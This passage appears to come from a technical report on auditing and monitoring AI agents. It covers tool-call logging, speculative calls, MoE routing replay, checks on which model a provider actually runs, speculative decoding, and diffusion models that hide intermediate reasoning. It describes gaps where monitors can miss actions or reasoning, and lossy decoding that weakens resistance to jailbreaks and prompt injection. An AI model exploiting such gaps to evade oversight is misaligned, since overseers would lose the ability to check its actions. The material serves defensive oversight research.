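A program can start several calls at once, so their order in a log may mean little. In Navid's test, the program's requests for the eight expense reports reached the harness in the order 7, 5, 8, 6, 3, 4, 2, 1. The order is harmless for lookups, but if two calls change the same record, the outcome can depend on which one finishes last, so an investigator needs start and end times for both. With parallel calls, transcripts without times for individual actions, like those from the Hugging Face attack, might not show the order of events.

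Grouping also makes partial failures easier to miss. If three of the 40 lookups fail and the program skips them, the summary might list four overdue customers without mentioning that it covers only 37. The harness could prevent this by adding its own count of completed and failed calls to the summary. Checking only whether the request succeeded isn't enough. Li warns that when a search tool reaches its usage limit, the request still succeeds and the error appears only in the program's output.

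A tool call can succeed even when it seems to have failed. If a result takes longer than about four minutes, Anthropic's system gives the program a timeout error, and Claude typically tries again. If the call was a payment and the payment system was just slow, the agent could pay twice. OpenAI therefore advises customers to make tools idempotent where possible, meaning that repeating a call has no further effect. The log should link each retry to the original call, or an investigator might mistake one decision for two.

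The major providers now supply identifiers that match tool calls with their results. Google added one to every tool call in March 2026, and *Gemini API tooling updates* (Cocirio and Schmid, 2026) describes these identifiers as especially critical for parallel calls. OpenAI and Anthropic also link each call to the program that made it.

### Tools on the provider's servers

When the AI company runs the tools itself, the customer's harness can't block individual calls and may not be able to log them. Google's *Combine built-in tools and function calling* lists what customers can see for each of its tools. They can see the queries for web searches, and the address of each web page and whether it loaded. The list doesn't include the page's text, and the page may have changed by the time an investigator looks at it. For searches of uploaded files, customers can't see the query or the response.

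Li's setup combines server-side tools with programs and uses a setting that keeps search results out of the response. A single request can run tools for many minutes before the customer receives anything, so Li raises the time limit to an hour. The four tool calls reported in the sample run are the four programs, and the searches inside them aren't counted. A customer could read the code, but if it contained a loop, they might not be able to tell from the code alone how many searches ran or what they returned.

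Anthropic's *Advisor tool* lets a model consult a second model, which runs on Anthropic's servers and receives the full transcript. Customers can read the advice from some advisor models but not from others. An agent might therefore change its approach because of advice that is missing from the customer's log.

The provider can still record all of this, so it is mainly customers and the investigators they hire who lose access, as with encrypted reasoning. A customer that needs its own record can replace a server-side tool with one it runs itself, but must then build and maintain it.

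### Calls made on a guess

With speculative calls, the system can send requests that the agent never chose to make. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea from speculative decoding, a similar technique for speeding up text generation. While a slow model or tool is working, a faster model predicts what it will return, and the system starts the call that would follow. If that turns out to be the right call, its result is already on its way. Otherwise, the system discards the result and continues as usual.

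In tests on chess, online shopping and web search, the system predicted the next action correctly up to 55% of the time and reduced total time by up to 20%. For a long task, the expected saving under the researchers' simplified assumptions is:

saving = p / (1 + p) × α / (α + β)

Here p is the chance that the system has guessed the right call, α is the speed of the guessing model and β is the speed of the real calls. Even perfect, instant guesses would cut the total time only in half, because this version looks just one step ahead.

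Making several guesses at once raises p, but it also produces more wrong calls. Suppose the system makes three different guesses per round, and one of them is right in 55% of rounds. It doesn't guess again during a step whose call it has already predicted, so a 40-step task has about 26 rounds (40 / 1.55). Those rounds produce almost 80 early calls, of which about 14 are useful and more than 60 are wrong.

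An agent's transcript might omit every wrongly guessed call, even though outside services received them. An investigator who compared the transcript with a database's access log would find dozens of requests with no apparent explanation. The harness should record every guessed call, the model that guessed it, and whether the system used the result. A monitor also has to check guessed calls before they run, because checking only the agent's confirmed actions would let unconfirmed calls through.

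Ye and colleagues say wrong guesses must be reversible or have no outside effects, and they name deleting records and placing orders as actions where naive speculation is harmful. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a later system that uses sandboxes to reverse changes to files and processes and doesn't speculate on actions whose effects it can't isolate.

Even with these limits, a simple web search can disclose a customer's name to another company, and no sandbox can undo that. Reversing a wrong guess may also erase the evidence of what it did, unless the harness saves a record first. Ye and colleagues list refunds as one way to repair a mistaken action, but a refunded order still leaves charges and messages for an investigator to explain. They also tested a version that tunes an operating system by applying guessed changes immediately and having a slower model review them afterward.

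### Tracing standards

Records from the harness, the program and the tools are easier to combine if they share a format. The open-source project OpenTelemetry develops common formats for this kind of data. Its basic record is a span, which covers one operation and gives its start time, end time and usually the operation that triggered it. Linked spans form a trace. For the overdue invoices, the program could have one span, with a span beneath it for each of the 40 lookups.

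OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes a span for tool calls, with fields for the tool's name, the call's identifier and any error. The arguments and results are optional, and by default the software shouldn't record prompts or outputs, because they are often large and sensitive. A default trace of the 40 lookups would show when each one ran and whether it failed, but not which customer it concerned or what the database returned. Companies also often store only a sample of their traces, which is usually enough to find slow software but may omit the trace an investigator needs.

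A company can turn on full recording without exposing customer data to all its engineers. OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with large or sensitive records store the content separately and put references to it in the trace. The company could then give an investigator access to the content while most staff see only the times and errors.

Traces can also span more than one company. The Model Context Protocol now has a standard place in each request for trace identifiers, so an investigator can match an agent's record of a call with the tool owner's record, if both sides kept records and agree to share them. In *MCP got an update, and OTel got a promotion*, Dotis (2026) reports that the protocol's July 2026 release candidate also began phasing out its own log format in favor of OpenTelemetry.

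These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and they had no official release as of August 21, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). The version from before the move has no standard field for marking a tool call as a guess or its result as discarded. Developers can add their own fields, but an outside auditor would then have to learn each company's labels.

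## Mixture-of-experts routing and repeatable results

Even with a complete trace, an investigator may need to check that the stated model produced the logged output. The obvious method is replay, which means running the logged input through the model again and comparing the outputs. But servers often return different text for the same input, even at a temperature of zero, where the model always outputs its top-scoring token. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models can make this worse, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different part of the network.

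### How rounding can swap two experts

In each MoE layer, the router multiplies the token's vector x by a table of learned weights to get a score sᵢ for every expert. The layer uses only the K experts with the highest scores. It turns those scores into weights gᵢ that add up to one, and combines the experts' outputs Eᵢ(x):

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)
y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Both sums cover only the chosen experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that researchers often use for this work, picks eight of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers.

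Suppose a much smaller layer picks two of four experts, and each expert outputs a single number. The same token goes through the layer twice, with slightly different rounding:

| Expert | Output | Score, first run | Score, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| B | 4 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| C | −2 | 1.000 | 1.001 |
| D | 3 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The first run uses A and B, and the second uses A and C:

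first run: 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 4 ≈ 1.81
second run: 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × (−2) ≈ 0.19

Changing two scores by 0.001 changed the output by about 1.6. If the layer had used all four experts every time, the output would have changed by only about 0.001.

Tokens often switch experts when a model processes the same text again. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 math problems in one software engine, then ran the same text through the model in another. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Two runs in the same engine would probably differ less.

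Most of the swaps had little effect. The two engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for only about one token in 4,000. Across four MoE models, that rate ranged from one in 440 to one in 58,000. An expert near the cutoff has the lowest weight of those chosen, so replacing it usually changes the layer's output only slightly. Still, such large differences were about ten times as common in Qwen3-30B-A3B as in a dense model from the same family.

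### Arithmetic that varies with batch size

Routing amplifies small numerical differences that come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives zero because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces unrepeatable output mainly to the way servers batch requests. Servers process many users' requests together, and the kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) split up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Unrepeatable output is often blamed on parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, but this is not the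 main cause, since a server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same results.

To measure the effect, the lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large MoE model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

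The lab fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on the smaller Qwen3-8B, the time to complete 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better attention kernel.

The lab didn't run the Feynman test on a dense model, so the test doesn't show how many of the 80 answers were due to routing. Dense models have the problem too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a dense Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they soon had almost nothing in common.

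Two widely used serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted batch-invariant kernels, which can slow every request in a batch. In one test by Gond and colleagues, only one of 11 requests in a batch needed repeatable output, yet total speed fell by 56%. They suggest this may be why developers mostly limit repeatable output to debugging and verification.

One system generates text in the usual way, then rechecks it 32 to 64 tokens at a time, adding numbers in a fixed order. If a token differs, the server returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction. The design borrows from speculative decoding, which also complicates replay.

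Newer systems keep the ordinary kernels and hold the batch shape constant instead. *CoRun* (2026) does this with padding. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that holding the shape constant increased response times by only 5.4% to 6.9%, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled them. Those figures are for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and batches of four, so the slowdown on a large, busy server could be very different.

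Repeatability is also easy to lose by accident. AI agents now write kernels, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) points out that the usual tests check whether a new kernel's results are close to a reference, not whether they stay identical across batch sizes. A faster kernel could pass those tests and still make the server's output unrepeatable.

All of these methods assume that the auditor uses the same type of chip and the same software versions as the original server, so a log that records only the model's name is not enough for exact replay.

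### When other users' requests compete for experts

Some MoE systems have a separate problem that batch-invariant arithmetic can't solve. To keep the load even, they limit how many tokens each expert can process at once. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) calculates the limit C as:

C = γ × N × K / E

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, K is the number of experts each token uses, E is the total number of experts, and γ sets each expert's spare capacity. With 1,024 tokens, two of 64 experts per token and γ = 1.25, each expert can take 40 tokens. If the router assigns 45 tokens to the same expert, that expert won't process five of them. The method in *Capacity-Aware Inference* drops the tokens with the lowest scores. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes a system that drops the tokens that come last, so a text with many line breaks could fill an expert and leave no room for later tokens.

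When a batch contains several users' requests, their tokens compete for the same places in each expert. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that the model's output is then repeatable only for the batch as a whole. To replay one customer's request exactly, an auditor would need either the other customers' requests, which the provider would have good privacy reasons to withhold, or a record of which tokens each expert had no room for.

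MoE models don't have to make inputs compete for limited expert capacity. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from one MoE model, so its setup evidently had no such competition. But customers can't easily tell whether a commercial provider limits expert capacity, so evaluators should ask.

### Logging the expert choices

Developers already have a reason to record which experts a model used. In reinforcement learning, one engine usually generates the text and another calculates how to adjust the model's weights. If the second engine sends tokens to different experts, training can become unstable. Ma and colleagues address this with a form of routing replay, which records the first engine's expert choices and makes the second engine use them. The second engine still calculates how much weight to give each chosen expert. An earlier version of routing replay, from a 2025 training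 method called GSPO, dealt only with routing changes that occur as training updates the model.

Replay reduced the share of tokens with a twofold difference in probability from about one in 4,000 to one in 170,000, and slowed training by about 3%. When the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on software engineering without replay, training collapsed after about 90 steps. Replay kept training stable and raised the model's best score on a standard coding benchmark from 31.8% to 38.6%.

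The same record could help an auditor recompute an MoE model's activations. It would not make the results exact, because ordinary rounding differences remain, but in Ma and colleagues' tests it brought the mismatch close to that of a dense model. Each choice takes two bytes in their format, so Qwen3-30B-A3B needs:

2 × 48 layers × 8 experts = 768 bytes per token

An agent task of two million tokens would produce a routing log of about 1.5 gigabytes, nearly 200 times the size of the text but only 1/128 the size of the KV cache. Seven bits are enough to identify one of 128 experts, so a more compact format could cut the log to about 0.7 gigabytes. Storing a log of either size is practical for a single high-stakes task. A provider that handles a trillion tokens a day would produce 768 terabytes of logs a day in the original format, so it would probably keep routing logs only for selected tasks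 or for a short time.

The log also has to record when the server recomputed earlier text. Ma and colleagues describe a problem this causes in training runs that update the model partway through a response. The server may process the earlier tokens again with the new weights, which gives each of those tokens a second set of expert choices. Later tokens then depend on the second set, even though the earlier tokens were generated using the first. An agent's server could create a similar mismatch by deleting a cache and rebuilding it later.

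Some researchers consider replay a flawed training method. *PR2* (2026) warns that it may prevent training from reaching experts that the updated router would choose, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) instead discards responses whose routing has changed too much. These concerns don't apply to auditing, because an auditor wants to know which experts the model used at the time.

### Checking which model a provider ran

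Customers learn little from an audit of a model if their provider is running a different one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which the outputs of 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models were statistically incompatible with the official weights. Some providers may do this deliberately to save money, but bugs can have similar effects. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a fault in its servers had degraded Claude's output for weeks before anyone detected it.

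Outsiders can't rely on an exact match when they rerun a request, so they need tests that tolerate harmless rounding differences. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) propose one in *TOPLOC*. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, which are less sensitive to rounding than small ones, and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. A verifier with the same weights processes the finished text in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares its values with the fingerprint.

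TOPLOC made no errors in its tests, which covered four models, altered prompts, two levels of numerical precision and several kinds of hardware. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC to check computers the organizers didn't control. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble with 8-bit versions of a model and slight fine-tuning. A provider could also cheat by writing the answer with a cheap model, then running the expensive one over the text once to produce valid fingerprints.

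Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close that gap by checking how the server chose each token. Many servers add random noise nᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's score zᵢ and output the token with the highest total:

total = zᵢ + T × nᵢ

A verifier who knows the random seed can recreate the noise and should nearly always pick the same token. In practice, more than 98% of tokens match. When a token doesn't match, the test measures how far its total score, including the noise, falls below that of the verifier's choice. It then averages these gaps over many tokens. With false alarms held to 1%, the test almost perfectly separated the original models from 4-bit versions within 300 tokens. A second version, which compares compressed activations, needed only two tokens.

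Verification was harder for Qwen3-30B-A3B than for the two dense models, and routing is a likely reason. When the researchers accepted results from two types of chip as honest, the standard score could no longer reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The standard score worked again when the provider and verifier used matching hardware. A score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps also worked.

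Most commercial services provide neither fingerprints nor seeds, so other tests use only the text they return. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) measured the error rates of two such tests, LLMmap and MET. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It measures how unlikely each response is under the claimed model. Legitimate changes in settings tend to shift all the responses together, so the test adjusts for that shift and counts the responses that are still highly unusual. An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in fees.

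| Test | What the tester needs | False alarms | Missed substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Weights and fingerprints | None in its tests | None in its tests |
| DiFR, token version | Weights and seed | Held to 1% | Almost none for 4-bit versions after 300 tokens |
| LLMmap | Text | 3% | 5% |
| MET | Text and samples from the real model | 4.67% | 18.67% |
| API-TAIL, with 10% of requests substituted | Weights and text | At most 6.9% | 31% or fewer in 13 of 16 settings, 58–100% in the other three |

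These rates come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the tests. MET, for example, caught none of the partial substitutions when *API-TAIL* adapted it to the harder case. API-TAIL's own test did worst on an earlier release of the same model. With typical user settings, it caught 69% of substitutions when one provider served that release and none when the developer's platform did. Failing a test is therefore much better evidence that a model was substituted than passing is that it wasn't.

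DiFR could also help check a log after an incident. If someone had rewritten part of an agent's reasoning, the new words would probably not match what the model would generate from the same seed and weights. The test would not reveal that someone had deleted an entire session, and it can't check tool results, because the model doesn't generate them.

TOPLOC, DiFR and API-TAIL require the weights, so independent outsiders can use them only on open-weight models. For Claude or GPT, an outside tester would need the developer to run the comparison or provide supervised access.

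### Whether people can read the experts

A routing log would be more useful if people knew what each expert does. Some evidence suggests that parts of MoE models are easier to interpret than parts of dense ones. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, in 12 models. They trained simple classifiers to recognize each concept from a few neurons, the individual values inside a feed-forward network or expert. In MoE models, one neuron was often nearly enough. Single-neuron classifiers did worse in dense models, and the gap was larger for MoE models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time.

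The comparison may favor MoE models because the researchers searched every expert for the best result, which gave them more places to find a good neuron, and tested each expert only on tokens the router had already sent to it. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also found clearer representations in MoE networks, but only in toy models with synthetic data.

Herbst and colleagues then had a language model write a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, based on the 20 passages where that expert had the most effect. A second model used the label to distinguish passages that activated the expert from passages that activated others. It scored above 0.8 out of 1 for most experts. One expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another continues the names of Iranian provinces and counties. Because the labels are based on each expert's strongest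 activations, they may miss much of what the expert does in other passages.

Other researchers doubt that each expert has a single specialty. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that the narrow topics in text far outnumber the experts in a layer, so each expert must handle many topics, which may be unrelated. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that models use across many subjects. These findings can be compatible with the labels, since an expert may respond most strongly to LaTeX brackets and still do minor work on all kinds of text.

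An overseer also can't assume that a chosen expert mattered, because the expert may have contributed almost nothing to the output. Herbst and colleagues therefore measured the size of each expert's contribution as well as whether the router picked it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) inspected a handful of examples from two MoE models and found that one or two experts accounted for most of the routed experts' influence in a layer, although the models picked eight or ten. A routing log lists every chosen expert, but it would also have to record the size of their contributions to show which ones mattered.

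Routing makes some interpretability methods more laborious. If a model uses eight of 128 experts for each token, each expert processes on average one token in 16, so researchers need about 16 times as much text to collect the same number of examples from inside it. Activation patching can also change the routing in later layers, so researchers have to decide whether to allow those changes or hold the routing fixed. A linear probe doesn't need the extra text if it reads the token's vector between layers, because that vector exists for every token in both dense and mixture-of-experts models.

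Routing mostly complicates replay. It leaves the written reasoning and tool calls as readable as before, and there is little reason to expect it to increase opaque serial depth. Labels for experts could help investigators, but those published so far mostly describe language and subject matter, which would be little help in explaining why an agent broke a rule. Oversight suffers most clearly when a provider lets different customers' tokens compete for experts and doesn't record the outcome. A developer can prevent that by keeping customers' requests in separate groups or logging the dropped tokens.

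## Speculative decoding and diffusion: producing several tokens at once

A standard model needs one forward pass for every token. On a lightly loaded server, most of each pass is spent moving weights and cache entries out of memory, leaving the chip's arithmetic units partly idle. Speculative decoding and diffusion both use this spare capacity to produce several tokens per pass. Speculative decoding, in its exact form, leaves the model's written reasoning as readable as before. Diffusion changes how the model writes its text, and some of the work happens in intermediate versions that an ordinary transcript omits.

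### Checking a cheap model's guesses

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) pairs the main model with a much smaller draft model. The draft model writes a few tokens one at a time. The main model then processes all of them in a single pass, producing its own probabilities for each position. The server then goes through the drafted tokens from left to right.

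Let p(x) be the main model's probability for a token x, and q(x) the draft model's. The server keeps a drafted token with probability:

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

So it always keeps a token that the main model rates at least as highly as the draft model does, and sometimes rejects one that the draft model favors too much. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which covers only the tokens that the draft model underrated:

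r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p(y) − q(y))

When the server rejects a drafted token, it discards the rest of the draft, because those tokens were generated to follow the rejected one. If it keeps the whole draft, the main model's checking pass also supplies one extra token.

Suppose there are three possible next tokens:

| Token | p | q | Chance of keeping it if drafted | Drafted and kept | Added after a rejection | Total |
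|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The server keeps the drafted token 80% of the time. When it rejects a token, that token is always B, and the server replaces it with A, the only token to which the draft model gave too low a probability. The resulting probabilities match p exactly.

This works for any p and q. The chance that the server drafts and keeps x is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). Let α be the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens, so a rejection has probability 1 − α. The denominator of the residual distribution is also 1 − α, so the two cancel and replacements add p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). The total is p(x), so a bad draft model slows the server down but can't change the output distribution.

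If every drafted token has the same independent chance α of acceptance, a draft of k tokens yields on average:

(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With an acceptance rate of α = 0.8 and k = 4 drafted tokens, each pass of the main model produces an average of (1 − 0.8⁵) / 0.2, or about 3.36 tokens. Leviathan and colleagues measured acceptance rates mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for draft models around a hundredth the size of the main one. An 11-billion-parameter translation model ran 2.6 times as fast with a 77-million-parameter draft model.

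A monitor that reads the text therefore loses nothing, even if the draft model carries unreadable state. *Make Every Draft Count* (2026) describes a draft model that keeps its internal vectors after the main model has rejected the tokens made from them. The vectors affect the draft model's guesses, but the main model still checks every token. The paper leaves open whether the main model could check the vectors directly. A design that did this would need its own assessment, because the proof covers only tokens.

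### Replay, probes and early release

Even when speculative decoding leaves the output distribution unchanged, the same seed can produce different text, because accepting and rejecting drafts uses random numbers. The text can change if someone turns speculation on, swaps the draft model or drafts five tokens instead of four, so an investigator needs all of those settings to replay an output exactly. At temperature zero, the random numbers don't matter, but checking several tokens together can still change the rounding.

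Bugs can also break the guarantee. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (2026) compares large samples of output with and without speculation. It detected two public defects in Transformers, a popular open-source library. In one, the model kept writing past a stop string, the text that should end generation, because the string ended partway through a block of drafted tokens. In the other, the library returned more tokens than the limit allowed. With one combination of settings, the software silently stopped speculating, so a record of the settings would have misstated how the server produced the text. The stop-string defect could matter for agents, since a harness may rely on a stop string to end the model's turn after a tool call.

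Activation monitors need more care because the main model computes activations for every drafted token it checks, including those the server then discards. With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 0.8, the server keeps 2.36 on average, so about 41% of the drafted positions belong to text that never appears. A probe that reads every position could raise an alarm about a sentence that only the draft model proposed. The simple fix is to wait until the server has decided which tokens to keep. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes a monitor that reads only the accepted text and saves work by reusing keys and values that the drafting component has already computed.

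Speculative decoding may even make activation monitors easier to build. Developers use the main model's activations to train draft models, so the serving system vLLM now has a feature for exporting activations. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) describes this feature. A monitor could use it too.

In this example, a server that streams its reply can also release up to five tokens at once, before a token-by-token monitor has checked any of them. The server can prevent this by holding each group until the monitor clears it, which adds a short delay. Tool calls are less of a problem because the harness has to wait for the complete call anyway.

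### Patterns in network traffic

When a guess is correct, the server sends several tokens together, which makes the packet bigger. Encryption hides the words but not the packet sizes. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to use the pattern of packet sizes to identify which of 50 medical questions had been asked. On a vLLM server that used a common drafting method, the classifier was right 77.6% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 24% at a temperature of 1, compared with 2% for random guessing. When the attacker could train only on similar questions, accuracy was 20–40%.

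Padding every packet to the same size nearly eliminated the leak but made packets 230 times as large. Sending tokens in bigger groups required no padding and cut the attack's accuracy by up to half. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes another way streaming leaks information, an attack that infers a conversation's topic from packet sizes and timing, even on some services that already group tokens.

This leak mainly harms users' privacy, but it also affects how companies should handle logs. A company that deletes the text from its logs but keeps the number of tokens per step may still be storing enough to identify a sensitive question. Outsiders could also use the leak to learn how a service works. *NetEcho* (2025) cites research in which traffic patterns revealed whether a service was using speculative decoding, which providers may not disclose.

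### When the draft model affects the answer

Lossy versions accept more of the draft than the exact rule allows. Leviathan and colleagues proposed an early one, which multiplies q(x) by a lenience factor l between 0 and 1 before the comparison:

min(1, p(x) / (l × q(x)))

With l = 0.5, the server in the example above would keep every drafted token, so the output would follow the draft model and B would overtake A as the most likely token. Under the rule, a token still can't become more than 1/l times as likely as it is under the main model, which here means twice as likely. For their translation model, the researchers calculated a speedup of 3.1 times at l = 0.5 and 5 times at l = 0.1, compared with 2.5 times for the exact rule.

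Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested what six lossy methods do to safety. They scored each system by how much of the main model's advantage over the draft model it kept:

retention = (system's score − draft's score) / (main model's score − draft's score)

| Models (draft and main) | Method | Resisting attacks | Coding and math |
|---|---|---|---|
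| Qwen3, 0.6B and 8B | Lossy, average | 74% | 90% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 8B | Exact | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3, 1B and 8B | Lossy, average | 72% | 87% |
| Llama 3, 1B and 8B | Exact | 95% | 95% |

The attacks were jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which plant instructions in the material it reads. Qwen3-8B resisted 89.5% of the jailbreaks on its own. An average retention of 78% on that test means the lossy systems resisted only about 74%. The averages include very permissive settings, so a cautious developer would lose less. However, resistance often began to fall when the server accepted about 30% of drafted tokens, while coding and math scores often did not fall until about 70%.

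The researchers trace the difference to the first few tokens of a reply, where a model starts to either refuse or comply. Their remedy applies the exact rule, or something close to it, at the beginning and relaxes it later. It reduced successful attacks by up to 92.4% and kept 99.8% of the speedup.

With a lossy method, an audit of the main model alone doesn't cover the system that customers use. The auditor has to test both models together, with the deployed acceptance rule and settings. A transcript also doesn't show which model chose each token. The log could record this with one extra bit per token, and would also need the draft model's version. A developer that checked only speed and accuracy could easily adopt a lossy method without noticing the loss of safety.

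### How DiffusionGemma revises a passage

A diffusion model writes a whole passage and then revises it. The best-studied example is DiffusionGemma, an experimental open-weight model that Google DeepMind made by fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3.8 billion active parameters. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the process:

1. The server fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens.
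2. In one forward pass, the model predicts the right token for every position. Attention runs in both directions, so the prediction for an early position can depend on later ones.
3. The server draws a token for each position. It keeps those the model is most certain about and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
4. It repeats the last two steps up to 48 times, stopping early once the predictions are confident and have stopped changing. The average is about 12 steps.

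A token that the server keeps in one step can still change in the next. Once a canvas is finished, its text is fixed, and the model starts the next canvas with that text as context. The model therefore writes a long answer left to right from one canvas to the next, but not within a canvas.

The model also passes a vector for each position from one step to the next. This vector is a blend of token vectors, like those in Soft Thinking. If the model gives "red" and "blue" similar probabilities at some position, the vector can represent both words even though the canvas can hold only one.

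DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens per pass, compared with three to six for good speculative decoding. It generates about 1,500 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, but is somewhat less capable than the model it came from. The speed advantage is largest when a chip serves one or a few users, because a server with many users can already keep its arithmetic units busy by batching requests. Large providers may therefore have less reason to switch than these speeds suggest.

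### Drafts that don't explain the answer

In ordinary written reasoning, each token can depend only on earlier ones, so the order of the text is some evidence of the order in which the model worked. On a diffusion canvas, earlier tokens can also depend on later ones. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. By the fourth step, the answer on the canvas was 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. A reader of the final text would see an answer followed by a justification, although the model had used the justification to correct the answer.

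*Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a follow-up by other researchers, reports that on easier problems the answer often settled before the reasoning text did. Replacing parts of that reasoning with random tokens rarely changed the answer. On problems where it did, the model tended to finish its reasoning before settling on an answer. A record of every denoising step would help an overseer tell these cases apart, which an ordinary transcript would not.

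Sometimes the final output omits a step the model needed. Engels and colleagues had the model continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told it to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some successful runs, the model wrote the 3 on intermediate canvases, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 did not appear in the output.

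Intermediate canvases can also contain parts of several answers at once. In the square-numbers example, the third step mixed a version with the two-digit answer 12 and one with a one-digit answer, which shifted all the following words by one position. Each token was readable, but a person would have had to work out which tokens belonged together. With code, the model often wrote the main loop before the variables it depends on. Random tokens fill the remaining positions, so early canvases look mostly like noise.

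### What researchers could decode

Engels and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, first calculated the model's opaque serial depth. If nobody can read what passes between steps, the upper bound is 608,016 for 48 steps, or 28.6 times the 21,235 for the original Gemma 4 model. With the usual 12 to 16 steps it would be about a third as large. If the intermediate states are readable, the bound falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times the original. (The same program gives the dense Gemma 4 31B a bound of 13,750, so in this family the mixture-of-experts model has the higher bound, contrary to what Brown-Cohen and colleagues expected.)

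The result therefore depends on whether people can read the vectors. To test this, the researchers removed most of the information from them. Performance on coding, math and science tests didn't change when they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only tokens with a probability above 3%. It fell when they kept fewer tokens. The follow-up study found that most of that drop came from the model getting stuck repeating a token. With more steps and gentler settings, keeping only the most likely token was nearly enough to maintain performance.

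Engels and colleagues then used 800 user prompts to check what the surviving tokens were. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of them, even at the first step, matched or resembled a token that ended up within ten positions. This definition of a match is generous, especially for common words and punctuation, but a token drawn at random from the vocabulary of 262,000 would meet it only about 0.4% of the time, so chance can't explain the result. In the eight-token version, many of the extra tokens at late steps matched nothing. They were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

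The vectors occasionally matter. When the follow-up researchers asked for a sentence that reads the same with its words in reverse order, the canvas began with "All leaves fall when leaves fall all" and then switched to "All for one and one for all". The second phrase gained probability in the vectors before it appeared on the canvas, and removing it from the vectors could prevent the switch. Even here, the vectors held a mixture of readable phrases.

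DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 also did about equally well on a public set of monitoring tests, which use the same metric as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. This result may not hold for a model with a larger canvas. DiffusionGemma's answers ran over many canvases, so much of its reasoning was left-to-right, but a model with a larger canvas might do all of its reasoning inside one. The evidence is also weaker because the researchers had to leave out several tests, including the only one on actual misbehavior, which they dropped because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it.

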